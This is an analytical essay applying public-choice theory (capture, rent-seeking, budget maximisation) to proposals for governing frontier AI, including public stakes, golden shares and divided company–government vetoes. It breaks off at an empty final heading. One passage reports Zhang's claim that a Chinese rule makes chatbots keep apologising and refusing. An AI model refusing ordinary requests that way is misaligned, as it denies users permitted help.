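In *The Paradox of Voting*, Steelman objects that one vote almost certainly won't affect anyone's well-being, so nobody has a moral duty to cast it. The premise is right, but a very small chance of a very large benefit can still be worth an hour. The exact odds matter more than this objection. Gelman, Nate Silver and Edlin estimated that an average voter in the 2008 US presidential election had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, and that voters in a few close states had about a 1 in 10 million chance. At the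 average odds, the $260 falls to $43 and the $60 to $10, which is less than the hour was worth.

Concern for others also gives people more reason to vote than to study the issues. Changing a wrong vote to a right one shifts the margin by two votes, so it is worth about $120 to a voter whose single vote was worth $60. If ten hours of reading has a one in ten chance of correcting her vote, the reading is worth $12, or $1.20 an hour. A real election settles many issues at once, which raises the stakes but also gives her much more to read. Gelman notes that the social benefit can motivate people to vote even if they don't perceive it accurately. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan therefore weaken the case that voters are selfish much more than they weaken Downs's case that voters are uninformed.

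### Agencies that want bigger budgets

Downs assumed that the winning party controls everything the government does. William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, dropped that assumption in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). The head of an agency can't keep its profits, but a larger budget tends to bring more staff, higher standing and better pay. Niskanen therefore supposed that agency heads seek the largest budget they can get. They can often get too much because they know what their agency's work costs and the legislature does not. The agency offers a given amount of work for a single total budget, and the legislature accepts if the work seems worth the price.

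Suppose an agency carries out safety inspections that cost $60,000 each. The first is worth $100,000 to the public, and each one after that is worth $10 less than the one before. The public gains most if the agency stops at 4,000 inspections, where one more would be worth what it costs. The public would then pay $240 million for inspections worth $320 million, a gain of $80 million. But the agency asks for $480 million to carry out 8,000 inspections. Those are worth $480 million in total, so a legislature that can only accept or reject the offer has no reason to refuse. The public loses the $80 million gain because every inspection after the first 4,000 or so is worth less than it costs, down to about $20,000 for the last one.

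Legislatures are usually less helpless than this. Gary Miller and Terry Moe pointed out in 1983 that a legislature can conceal how much it would pay, ask the agency to price different amounts of work, and investigate costs. Niskanen later decided that officials care most about the discretionary part of the budget, which is what is left after the necessary costs. On that view, the agency in the example would carry out the right number of inspections, 4,000, but charge $320 million and spend the extra $80 million on comforts or favourite projects. The public gains nothing under either version of the theory. Whether an agency behaves like this depends heavily on how well the legislature can see the agency's costs.

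### Regulation as something industries buy

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries usually acquire the regulation meant to restrain them and shape it for their own benefit. The state can give an industry cash, keep out new competitors, restrict substitute products or fix prices. Established firms generally prefer barriers to entry over cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share.

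One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States tended to allow heavier trucks where many farmers owned trucks, and also where the railways mostly carried freight over long distances, at which trucks could not yet compete well. The limits thus seemed to depend on how strong the interests on each side were.

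Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to regulate, can happen without bribes. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists subtler routes, including the industry's greater expertise, the movement of staff between regulators and firms, and firms' influence over what regulators discuss. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) opposes a centralised government regulator for AI partly because of such political-economy concerns.

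Sam Peltzman made Stigler's theory less one-sided in 1976. A politician who wants support will not give an industry everything it asks for, because consumers also vote and notice a large enough loss. In the example, politicians might let the four firms take $6 from each adult but not $10, because the extra $4 would lose more votes than the firms' help could win back. Peltzman's theory predicts a compromise that favours the organised side but shifts when the public starts paying attention.

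The theory had trouble explaining why Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, against the wishes of most of the protected firms and their unions. Peltzman replied in 1989 that regulation had often raised costs until the firms had little profit left to defend, but he conceded that trucking did not fit this explanation well. A theory that can explain both why regulations are adopted and why they are removed also needs to predict which will happen.

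### The cost of competing for favours

The calculation so far counts the firms' $2 billion as a transfer and only the remaining $600 million as a loss to society. Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that this understates the damage. Theft is also a transfer, but burglars spend time and money on burgling and householders spend money on locks. Firms that expect a $2 billion favour will also spend money to get it. If the four firms spend $1 billion on lobbyists, lawyers and public relations, society loses what those people could otherwise have produced, and the total cost of the rule rises to $1.6 billion. In the extreme case, the firms spend the whole $2 billion and society loses $2.6 billion.

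Anne Krueger gave this activity its name, rent-seeking, in 1974. She studied countries that limited imports through licences, which were valuable because imported goods sold for much more than they cost. She estimated that the favours people could compete for were worth about 7 per cent of national income in India in 1964, and that import licences alone were worth about 15 per cent of national product in Turkey in 1968. These figures measure the value of the favours, however, and people may have spent less than that to win them. A bribe also transfers money rather than wasting work, although people may waste effort competing for the jobs that attract bribes.

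In the United States, firms seem to spend surprisingly little on politics compared with what government decisions are worth to them, a puzzle Tullock himself raised. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued in 2003 that campaign contributions look more like political participation than investment, since firms would contribute far more if the money bought favours at such high returns. A public-choice theorist can answer that contributions are only a small part of what firms spend on influence, or that politicians sell favours cheaply because they compete with each other. But if favours are cheap, firms waste less money buying them, so critics who say government is easily bought cannot also assume that firms waste fortunes on it.

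### Do equal motives lead to equal results?

Even if officials are as self-interested as executives, it does not follow that they would serve narrow interests just as often unless public office and private business also reward the same conduct. Many arguments against government stewardship leave out this second premise.

In Downs's own model, when voters know everything, a selfish party rejects the rule that benefits four firms because supporting it would lose far too many votes. When voters know little, the same party may accept the rule in return for campaign money. The party is equally selfish in both cases. Its choice depends on how much voters know, which a free press, disclosure laws or a noisy opposition could affect.

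The same person would also face different rewards in different jobs. As chief executive of one of the four firms, with a 1 per cent stake in it, she would gain $5 million from the rule. As a legislator, she could not lawfully keep any of the money, and she would have to weigh the firms' help against the risk that voters would find out. As a judge with a secure post and a fixed salary, she would have little to gain either way.

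Government can also be the worse steward because officials and executives are rewarded differently. A chief executive who wastes $1 billion on a bad product reduces the value of her own shares, while an official who wastes $1 billion of tax revenue usually loses nothing personally. Customers can refuse a company's product, but government, as Downs defines it, has the power to coerce everyone else. Officials who are only as selfish as executives could therefore do more harm. But bystanders harmed by a company's product have no more choice than taxpayers do.

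Buchanan did not think that motives settled the matter. In *The Threat of Leviathan* (1975), he asks people to stop looking for evil men and look instead at institutions run by ordinary people. The foreword to his *Politics as Public Choice* describes a choice between imperfect markets and imperfect governments, to be made case by case, with no automatic presumption for or against government action. Either side commits what economists call the nirvana fallacy if it judges a real institution against an ideal one.

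Behavioural symmetry undermines the common argument that government is safer because officials have better motives, but not the argument that elections, courts and public records give officials better reasons to behave well. Public-choice theorists can refute the second argument only by showing that those restraints fail in practice.

### Rules designed for bad rulers

Writing mainly about constitutions in *The Power to Tax* (1980) and *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan argued that rules should be designed for self-interested rulers, even if many officials are not selfish. They reasoned that people choosing the rules don't know who will hold power under them, so they should plan for bad rulers much as an engineer builds a bridge for heavier traffic than it usually carries. In the eighteenth century, David Hume had similarly advised constitution-makers to suppose every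 man a knave.

This argument is stronger the more damage a bad ruler can do. Suppose nine rulers in ten are good, and wide discretion lets a good ruler provide an extra $1 billion in benefits. If a bad ruler with the same discretion would do $20 billion of harm, discretion loses $1.1 billion on average, and a society should restrict it. If the harm would be only $5 billion, discretion gains $400 million on average. Brennan and Buchanan also expected selfish conduct to spread, because officials who act selfishly gain an advantage over those who don't.

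The economist Bruno Frey objected in 1997 that a constitution designed for knaves may create more of them, because people who feel distrusted may stop acting on conscience and do only what the rules enforce. In the $5 billion example, suppose strict rules prevent the abuse but also make good officials do the minimum. The rules then save $500 million on average but cost at least the $900 million of extra good that the nine good officials would have done. Brennan and Buchanan have a good answer where a single abuse could be ruinous, since preventing it may be worth even a large loss of goodwill. For routine decisions, Frey's objection is often stronger.

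The argument also applies to companies. Someone choosing rules for companies without knowing who will run them should assume that the executives will be self-interested, for the same reason.

### Has the theory passed its tests?

In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), Donald Green and Ian Shapiro surveyed rational choice research in political science, a large part of which is public choice, and found very little that researchers had tested well. They argued that researchers too often explained facts they already knew, made predictions too vague to fail, or looked only for confirming examples. When a prediction failed, researchers tended to adjust the theory or decide that it did not apply to that case.

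Voter turnout was one of their main examples. With p close to zero, a selfish voter should stay at home, yet tens of millions of people vote. The term D fixes this, but if researchers infer its size from the fact that people voted, it can explain any level of turnout. *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), a retrospective on Riker and Ordeshook's article, acknowledges the worry that D made voting rational only by making rationality a tautology.

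It also gives the best reply, which is that the article originally aimed to show that people respond to how competitive an election is. The theory may be poor at predicting how many people vote but better at predicting changes, such as higher turnout when a race is close or voting is easy. Other defenders answered Green and Shapiro that political science had no better general theory, and that a weak theory is worth having until someone finds a better one. That is a fair reason to continue the research, but it does little to justify basing a constitution on the theory. Predictions about changes are also less useful for choosing a steward, because that choice depends on how often officials serve narrow interests, not only on what would make them do so more often.

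### Would political competition fix the problem?

The economist Donald Wittman accepted the assumption of self-interest but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995), he argued that political markets work about as well as economic ones. Economists who believe that competition disciplines firms, even though shoppers know little chemistry or engineering, should expect it to discipline politicians too. A rival candidate who discovers the four firms' rule can win votes by telling people about it. Parties have reputations to protect, and voters can discount claims from people with an obvious interest. Wittman thought that theories of government failure rely on an unstated assumption of very foolish voters, very little competition or very high bargaining costs.

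Ignorant voters may not matter much if their mistakes cancel out. Suppose 100 million people vote on the rule, but only 1 million understand it. If the other 99 million vote at random, their votes for and against will usually end up within about 20,000 of each other, so the informed million will decide the result.

The economist Bryan Caplan gave the main public-choice answer in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). He compared the American public's economic beliefs with those of economists and found that the public's errors leaned in particular directions, such as too much hostility to foreign trade. Errors like these do not cancel out: if the 99 million uninformed voters favour the wrong side by only 51 to 49, that side gains a lead of 1.98 million votes, more than enough to outvote the informed million. Caplan thinks voters indulge comfortable beliefs because a mistaken vote does the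 voter almost no harm, whereas a shopper bears the consequences of her own mistakes.

If Caplan is right, political competition makes the problem worse, because parties compete to supply bad policies that voters want. This is a different failure from the one Stigler described, because a government that follows a popular mistake harms most people without serving a narrow interest. Caplan's evidence therefore supports the claim that elected governments decide badly more than the claim that they are captured. Wittman's reply is also much stronger for rules that a rival can discover and explain than for decisions officials make in secret.

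### Are public servants different?

The symmetry assumption is that people bring the same motives to public and private work, but the two may attract different people. James Perry and Lois Wise proposed in 1990 that some people have a public-service motivation, a disposition to respond to motives found mainly in public institutions. Perry later built a questionnaire to measure it, with items on interest in policy-making, commitment to the public interest, compassion and self-sacrifice. Public employees often score higher than private employees on such measures.

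Public-choice theorists can answer that it is easy to profess good motives on a questionnaire. Experiments that give people a chance to cheat for money are harder to dismiss, but their results conflict. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and paid them according to the numbers they reported. Students whose reports were suspiciously high were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues used a similar method in Denmark, which has very little corruption, and found that the more honest students preferred public service. A plausible explanation is that dishonest people seek public jobs where those jobs offer chances to profit from dishonesty. If so, the character of officials depends partly on the institution they join, and neither the assumption that officials have the same motives as everyone else nor the public-service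 ideal holds everywhere.

A dedicated official can still cause the problems Niskanen described. Someone who believes in safety inspections has as much reason to ask for 8,000 of them as someone who wants a higher salary, and may argue for them more convincingly. She may also trust industry experts who seem to share her goals. Public-service motivation therefore protects better against officials who sell favours than against officials who overrate their own work or hear mainly from one side.

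## The public-choice argument applied to AI

A government AI regulator would hear from many groups besides the AI companies, and Ball expects most of them to want something from it. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers, bankers and journalists, whose industries include some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A single agency with authority over all frontier AI, which Ball calls a "legal chokepoint", would give each of these groups an obvious place to apply pressure.

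### Protecting the professions

Ball's example is a rule that a licensed professional must review any AI output that competes with the profession's own work. Suppose an AI system can draft a will for $20 and the rule adds a $200 fee for a lawyer to review it. If 3 million people still buy these wills each year, they pay lawyers an extra $600 million a year, and other people go without a will. Lawyers already have professional associations to campaign for the rule, while their customers are the kind of large, scattered group that Olson argued is hard to organise. Whether the rule serves a narrow interest depends on how many serious mistakes the lawyers catch, and lawyers are well placed to exaggerate the number.

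AI companies could capture the regulator too, but Ball worries less about them, since the technology industry has rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that keep out competitors. That record may not predict how AI developers will behave, because they could gain much more from regulation.

Ball would rather legislatures settle these conflicts, because weighing one group's income against everyone else's savings is a political decision rather than a technical one. But his example is a bill in the Nevada Senate, so some legislators are evidently open to such rules too. Still, a legislature has to vote in public, and a Nevada law would bind only Nevada. Ball acknowledges that special interests would try to shape almost any AI regulation, but he argues that having a single regulator for a technology with so many uses makes the problem worse. He proposes competing private overseers instead.

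One of his practical objections fits public-choice theory less well. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces US export controls on AI chips. The controls have often had support from both parties, but Ball reported in 2025 that Congress had given the bureau too little money to enforce them and that it relied on outdated computer systems. Niskanen's theory predicts that an agency's budget will be too large. A budget that is too small can also lead to capture, because an AI regulator short of staff and equipment would have to rely more on what the companies told it.

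### Favouritism and control of speech

In his 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer argues mainly against public ownership of AI companies, including minority stakes. He says a government with shares in these companies has to decide which firms to support, which technical approaches to pursue and which uses to allow. Companies would then do better by pleasing officials than by improving their products. This would also hurt firms that do not exist yet, and Thierer points out that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies a few years ago. He also cites reports by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, that found state-owned enterprises suffer from political interference and can be used for patronage. The passages he quotes do not show that private firms in the same industries serve the public better.

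Thierer sees similar dangers in regulation that stops short of ownership. In *The Economics of Regulation* (1971), the economist Alfred Kahn argued that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to depend on the existing companies because they provide the service, so it protects them and gradually treats their interests as the public's. In the late 1970s, President Jimmy Carter appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' routes and fares. Kahn decided that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers, and he worked with fellow Democrats to dismantle it.

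Federal control of routes and fares began in 1938 and lasted 40 years, so the board's history supports Thierer's view that capture can last a long time. Elected politicians did end that control, but few people would accept so slow a correction for frontier AI.

Political control of speech could be even harder to correct, because it can weaken the elections meant to correct it. Thierer's example is Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over late-night hosts' comments about Trump. The commission has this power without owning the broadcasters because it licenses them to serve "the public interest", a phrase vague enough to let a chairman object to almost anything. With similar power over AI companies, officials could influence what chatbots tell millions of people about those same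 officials.

A private owner can also slant a model. Thierer relies on competition between many models to protect against this, and he contrasts state control with thousands of entrepreneurs trying out ideas in open markets. This fairly describes the companies that build products on AI models, but only a handful of companies build the frontier models.

### Ideal governments and ideal markets

On that point Thierer comes close to judging a real government against an ideal market. Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, accuses many advocates of state control of judging a real market against an ideal government, which is the usual form of the nirvana fallacy. The idea comes from the economist Harold Demsetz, who criticised Kenneth Arrow in 1969. Arrow had argued that private firms spend too little on research because it is risky, so government or some other body outside the market should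 pay for it. Demsetz replied that a fault in the market does not show that government would do better.

Zhang finds the same gap in proposals to license and audit AI models. Supporters describe the companies' profit motive but often fail to ask whether officials have the expertise, information and speed the job needs.

Demsetz also objected to reformers who ignore the drawbacks of their remedy, and to those whose plans would work only if people were different. Zhang's example of the first mistake is a Chinese regulation on generative AI that forbids so many outputs that it amounts to a zero-risk standard. According to Zhang, the regulation makes providers so cautious that their chatbots keep apologising and refusing. Zhang's example of the second mistake is the demand that AI systems explain their decisions more fully than anyone expects humans to.

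Zhang says that the essay does not challenge the conclusion of any specific proposal. These grounds alone would not be enough to do so, because an incomplete argument can still have a true conclusion. A supporter of licensing can supply the missing comparison. The same test applies to Zhang's own claim that companies will keep making their systems safer if market forces are strong enough. Zhang considers self-regulation most effective when users can see the improvement. Someone paying for a chatbot will notice if it makes fewer mistakes, but she cannot tell whether it would help a stranger build a weapon, and she has little reason to pay more for one that would not.

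### What a public shareholder stands to gain

A government that owns part of a company may also regulate it, buy from it and enforce competition law against it. As a shareholder, it gains when the company's value rises, even if that happens because the government dropped a safety rule or kept out a competitor.

Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counted 43 government deals for shares, or for rights to acquire them, by October 2026. The government invested $8.9 billion in Intel, and its stake was worth as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion. At that price, a rule that cut Intel's value by a tenth would cost the government about $4 billion. Officials can also own shares personally. CBS News reports that Trump, who has considered a federal stake in Nvidia, holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of its stock. The White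 House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

The smallest of the proposed government stakes in AI companies comes from the industry itself. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, cites a Financial Times report valuing OpenAI's 5% offer at $42.6 billion, based on its March valuation of $852 billion. If the government also held equal stakes in Anthropic, Google and Meta, it would have no financial reason to favour one of the four over another, but it would still have a reason to protect them all from a newcomer. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* describes the talks as early and adds that public ownership would make a bailout more likely if OpenAI's finances deteriorated.

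Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, counts OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for public wealth funds in favour of his plan. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, writing on Schneier on Security, see the industry's openness to the idea as a warning, because they think AI billionaires expect to get back more in favourable policy than they give up in stock. A small public stake is much better suited to buying favour than a large one. After giving away 5 per cent, OpenAI's other shareholders would recover their loss if friendlier policy raised the company's value by about 5.3 per cent, whereas after giving away half they would need the value to double.

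Mike Masnick gives a different account of who is pressuring whom. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), he describes the proposed stakes as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. Public-choice theory fits both accounts, because an official can profit from withdrawing a threat as well as from granting a favour.

Bernie Sanders's bill is harder to criticise as a cheap way to buy favour, but it creates its own conflicts. Companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares, according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, and Newsday (2026) reports that any new AI company reaching the bill's threshold would also have to pay. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. *Sanders Introduces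 Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by the senator's office, estimates that a 5 per cent annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000.

The commissioners' decision would depend on which losses they count. Take the earlier company worth $100 billion, with a release that would earn $2 billion but has a 1 per cent chance of doing $500 billion of damage. If the fund owns half the company, it gains $1 billion from the release and loses $500 million on average through the risk to its shares. Commissioners who looked only at the fund's value would therefore approve the release. But it would also leave other people with an average loss of $4 billion that the company could not pay. If the commissioners also counted that loss, they would block the release, which is what Sanders wants them to do.

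Voters might not thank elected officials for a safety rule that reduced the fund's value. If the value fell by 10 per cent, each person's annual payment would fall by about $100. People would notice the smaller payment but not the accident that the rule had prevented.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier predict that the financial motive will win. They write that the Norwegian wealth fund's large holdings do not seem to have made oil companies any greener, and that dependence on those companies has held the Norwegian government back on climate policy. They add that public pension funds in the United States also put returns first. They would instead tax AI companies, for example on the energy their data centres use, and have governments build models for public institutions to run in competition with private ones. Their objection therefore does not come from hostility to the public sector.

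A tax does not remove the conflict, however. Revenue from a tax on data centres' energy grows with the number of data centres, so a government that relied on it would have a reason to want more of them. Norway, for example, depends on oil through its heavy taxes on oil profits as well as through its shares. The main advantage of an industry-wide tax is that the government gains nothing by favouring one company over another.

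### A veto without dividends

The government can also hold a veto over a company's decisions without a financial interest in the company. Its "golden share" in US Steel lets it block the transfer of jobs abroad, a change of headquarters and some plant closures, among other things, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The share pays no dividends and carries no other votes.

In September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing raw steel at its Granite City Works in Illinois, a plant Thierer calls unprofitable. According to WTTW's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use the golden share to block this, and the company reversed its decision. The local member of Congress, Nikki Budzinski, called the reversal a "hard-fought win" for steelworkers and the community (Transport Topics, 2025).

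The case looks like one of Olson's examples, in which workers at one plant gain a lot while the cost falls on shareholders and perhaps on everyone who buys steel. But Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, wrote that national security depends on the company's plants staying open. If that is true of Granite City, the whole country benefits. Illinois has also voted Democratic in every presidential election since 1992, so the decision is hard to explain as a bid for votes in a close state. The case does show that someone who holds a veto without a profit motive can still face many other pressures.

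Trump's letter also says that he holds the share. The Associated Press drew the same conclusion from disclosures to the financial regulator in *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025). Voters unhappy with how a president used such a veto could elect someone else, but the new president would not have the same powers. A golden share in an AI company would be easier to defend if it belonged to an office and covered only dangerous releases.

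### A fund that cannot vote

Kalash accepts that public shareholding creates a conflict and tries to contain it. A ring-fenced public fund, separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, would hold the shares. The government would limit or give up its votes, and either take no board seats or give them to independent trustees with a narrow financial brief. The government would have no special power over what models produce. Independent regulators and courts would enforce the same safety, liability and competition laws against the company as against any other. The government would put its contracts out to open tender, and the company could not count on a rescue.

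These rules separate the shareholder from the regulator but not from the legislature. Congress would still write liability and competition law, knowing that a strict law could reduce the fund's value. Kalash would keep the returns out of the general budget, which should make politicians less dependent on them. But he suggests spending the money on programmes such as worker retraining and public computing, and the people who ran or used them would have a reason to want AI companies to prosper.

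Kalash's remedy also leaves out the power to block releases, which Bernie Sanders wants public ownership to provide. Without that power, the safety laws would matter far more than the shares to someone worried about a catastrophe.

In October, Anthropic promised 5 per cent of its shares to a new public benefit fund inside the company, subject to stockholders' approval, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The plan involves no public shareholder, so no regulator would profit from the shares, but it is unclear who would choose the beneficiaries or how much outsiders could see.

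### Would a weaker government help the companies?

People who argue from regulatory capture assume that companies will influence policy to serve their narrow interests if they can. It is hard to see why the same companies would behave better if there were no policy to influence. A company that would lobby against a safety test to save $1 billion can save that money, and the lobbyists' fees, in a country that does not require the test. Weakening the government would then give the company what it would otherwise have to lobby for. Ball himself warns that frontier AI companies could gain a lot of power over politics and regulation.

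This reply is strongest against people who oppose all regulation of AI, which neither Ball nor Thierer does. Ball thinks developers should bear at least some of the cost of the harm their systems do to others, and Thierer accepts broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

The reply works well for exemptions from safety rules but much less well for privileges that only a state can grant. Only a government can lawfully ban a rival's product, refuse the rival a licence or make taxpayers pay for something they would never have bought. US airlines needed the Civil Aeronautics Board to keep newcomers off their routes. Anthropic disabled its Mythos and Fable models in June to comply with a government directive, which no competitor could have issued. A dominant company can still buy its rivals or tie customers into exclusive contracts, but restraining that takes a government strong enough to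 enforce competition law.

Whether a captured regulator is better than none therefore depends on which favours it grants. Suppose companies plan ten harmful releases, each of which would cost other people $1 billion more than it earned. A regulator so badly captured that it stops only three still saves $3 billion. But if the companies also persuade it to block a newcomer's product worth $5 billion to the public, the country would be better off without the regulator.

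It is hard to give officials the power to stop dangerous releases without also giving them the power to keep out established companies' rivals. A safety test that costs $50 million is a minor expense for a frontier developer but could put a start-up out of business. Exempting small companies would help, provided they are not building equally dangerous models.

### How far the objections reach

The public-choice objections apply very unevenly to the different forms of government control.

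| Objection | Ownership or voting shares | Non-voting shares | Regulator with wide powers | Veto limited to severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professions seek protection from AI | Strong, if officials direct what the company sells | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Officials favour particular companies | Strong | Moderate, if the government holds shares in only some of them | Strong | Moderate, if officials choose whom to stop |
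| Officials influence what models produce | Strong | Weak, apart from informal pressure | Strong if the criteria are vague | Weak if the criteria are precise |
| The government profits when companies do | Strong | Strong | Weak, apart from taxes | Weak, apart from taxes |

The nirvana objection applies equally to all four, and to leaving the companies in charge, because it only asks for a fair comparison.

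A veto limited to severe risks avoids most of the objections. Lawyers would gain little from a power to suspend models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Congress made a similar distinction for airlines when it gave up control of routes and fares but left safety to a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration. Kahn's argument concerned commissions responsible for an industry's commercial performance, which a pure safety regulator is not. It would apply to a regulator that also had to promote the industry, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did.

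Even a narrow veto could be used for favouritism, because suspending one company's best model for a few weeks could be worth billions to its competitors. The federal judge in Anthropic's draft has less reason to do the president a favour than the cabinet department in the AI Kill Switch Act has. But a judge is unlikely to be an expert on AI, and would have to learn how dangerous the model was from the company and the officials asking for the suspension.

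## The case for dividing control between companies and government

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department needs a judge's agreement to suspend a model, and the judge can act only at the department's request. Some people would apply this kind of divided control to powerful AI much more broadly. They accept that companies will neglect bystanders when safety costs money, as well as the public-choice point that officials look after their own careers and supporters. They conclude that neither a company nor a government should control powerful AI alone.

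### Ambition against ambition

The best-known version of this argument is about government itself, and James Madison made it in Federalist No. 51, a 1788 newspaper essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. He assumed that officials would want to keep and extend their power, and he proposed to make use of that desire. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He wanted each branch of government to have the means to resist the others, and its members to have personal reasons to do so. A senator who blocks an overreaching president protects the public even if he cares only about the Senate's standing. Madison still considered elections the main control on government, and he called arrangements like these "auxiliary precautions".

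Dividing control works only if the parties are fairly independent of each other. Madison wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others or setting their pay. AI companies and the US government are only partly independent. Federal agencies buy AI from companies they might one day have to stop, and politicians raise campaign money from the industry.

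A company also differs from a branch of government because voters never gave it authority, so it can't justify its veto by claiming to represent the public. The case for the veto is that the company knows its own system best and has different reasons for refusing to do something than officials have.

### A company and a government that must both agree

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes an arrangement with two vetoes. One or more companies would build AGI, people and governments around the world could buy their shares, and the host government would regulate the companies while promising not to seize them. Bostrom thinks the present situation roughly approximates this model. He offers the model for comparison with other plans and is not strongly committed to it.

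The company would decide what to develop, whom to sell it to, at what price and on what conditions. The host government could block a line of development or a release, and could insist on security measures such as vetting staff. In the full version of the model, the government would give up the option to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell.

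Either the company or the government could therefore block a dangerous system. Bostrom contrasts this with a state project like the Manhattan Project, which had only one veto point. Most of Congress could not restrain that project because only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed. Harry Truman, the vice president, did not learn of it until President Roosevelt died.

The government's veto is the main safeguard against company greed. Wide ownership might help too, since shareholders also live in the world that the company's products change. Property law protects against self-interested officials, as do owners in many countries who would object to a seizure. Bostrom also suggests putting some data centres abroad, or giving several foreign countries cryptographic keys so that the data centres would shut down unless enough of those countries kept sending approval.

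He trusts property rights more than treaties. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States agreed to keep cooperating on atomic energy afterwards, but Congress ended the cooperation in 1946. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, but it cannot override the constitutional right to compensation, which also protects foreign shareholders. MacAskill's coalition of democracies would be vulnerable in the same way because it would depend on an agreement between governments.

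Bostrom also argues that open investment would represent the world better than an American state project. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a project owned equally by all Americans scores about 0.96 on the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything. Bostrom puts global share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

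However, the result depends on the measure. In the American project, no 1 per cent of the world's people could hold more than about 24 per cent of the control. The richest 1 per cent already own almost half of global wealth, and share ownership is even more concentrated. If the worry is control by a small group, the American project looks better in theory, provided that citizens really do control it equally.

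Voting rules could concentrate control of the company much further. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1 per cent of the company's shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held the lowest class, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but founders have little reason to give theirs up.

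### When two vetoes become one

Bostrom wants political and economic elites to invest in the company because they would then oppose confiscating it. But a senator who owned shares would also lose money if the government blocked the company's best model, so the investments that protect the company from confiscation also make the government's veto less reliable.

Companies and officials could collude without a secret bargain. Bostrom observes that American defence contractors have protected themselves from expropriation by lobbying, hiring through the "revolving door" between government and industry, and spreading factories across key political districts. An AI company could use similar methods to protect itself from a safety veto. In the single-company version of his model, the government might also hinder competitors and waive antitrust enforcement, which would give the company a monopoly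 and officials a rich ally that owed its position to them.

Collusion is harder when several companies compete, but the companies' vetoes matter much less. Bostrom notes that if one company forgoes a profitable but harmful product, another may supply it. Suppose five companies could each release the same harmful system, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is about 33 per cent, so about two times in three the public would have to rely on the government's veto alone.

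### The arithmetic of a second veto

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this kind of arrangement in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared organisations in which a project needs everyone's approval with those in which one approval is enough. Requiring more approvals lets through fewer bad projects but also blocks more good ones.

Suppose companies propose 100 harmful releases and 100 beneficial ones, and each reviewer makes the wrong decision a fifth of the time.

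| Who must approve | Harmful releases that go ahead | Beneficial releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 20 |
| Two reviewers whose mistakes are independent | 4 | 36 |
| Two reviewers who always make the same mistakes | 20 | 20 |

An independent second veto stops 16 more harmful releases but also blocks 16 more beneficial ones. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a harmful release typically does much more damage than a beneficial one does good, as with a model that could help someone start an epidemic. It isn't worthwhile for ordinary software, where most releases are useful and mistakes are easy to fix. If the two reviewers collude, the second keeps its formal role but changes nothing, as the last row of the table shows.

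Vetoes also don't prevent harmful inaction. Suppose a company learns that a model it has released can help attackers disable water systems, and a repair would cost $200 million. If the company does nothing, the government has no proposal to veto. Dividing control could make the problem worse, because if withdrawing the model also required both parties' consent, the company could keep it in use by refusing.

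A sensible design would therefore require both parties to agree to a release but let either one suspend it. Even then, someone needs the power to make others act, through a legal duty to repair the model, the threat of a negligence lawsuit, or a public budget to protect the water systems. Bostrom's host government could impose such duties by regulation, but officials could misuse that power to command in ways that a veto alone would not allow.

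Inaction can also preserve a bad rule. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policy generally becomes harder to change as more parties have to consent. If a threshold for dangerous models is far too high, a company that benefits from it will be reluctant to agree to a lower one.

### Private certifiers with public licences

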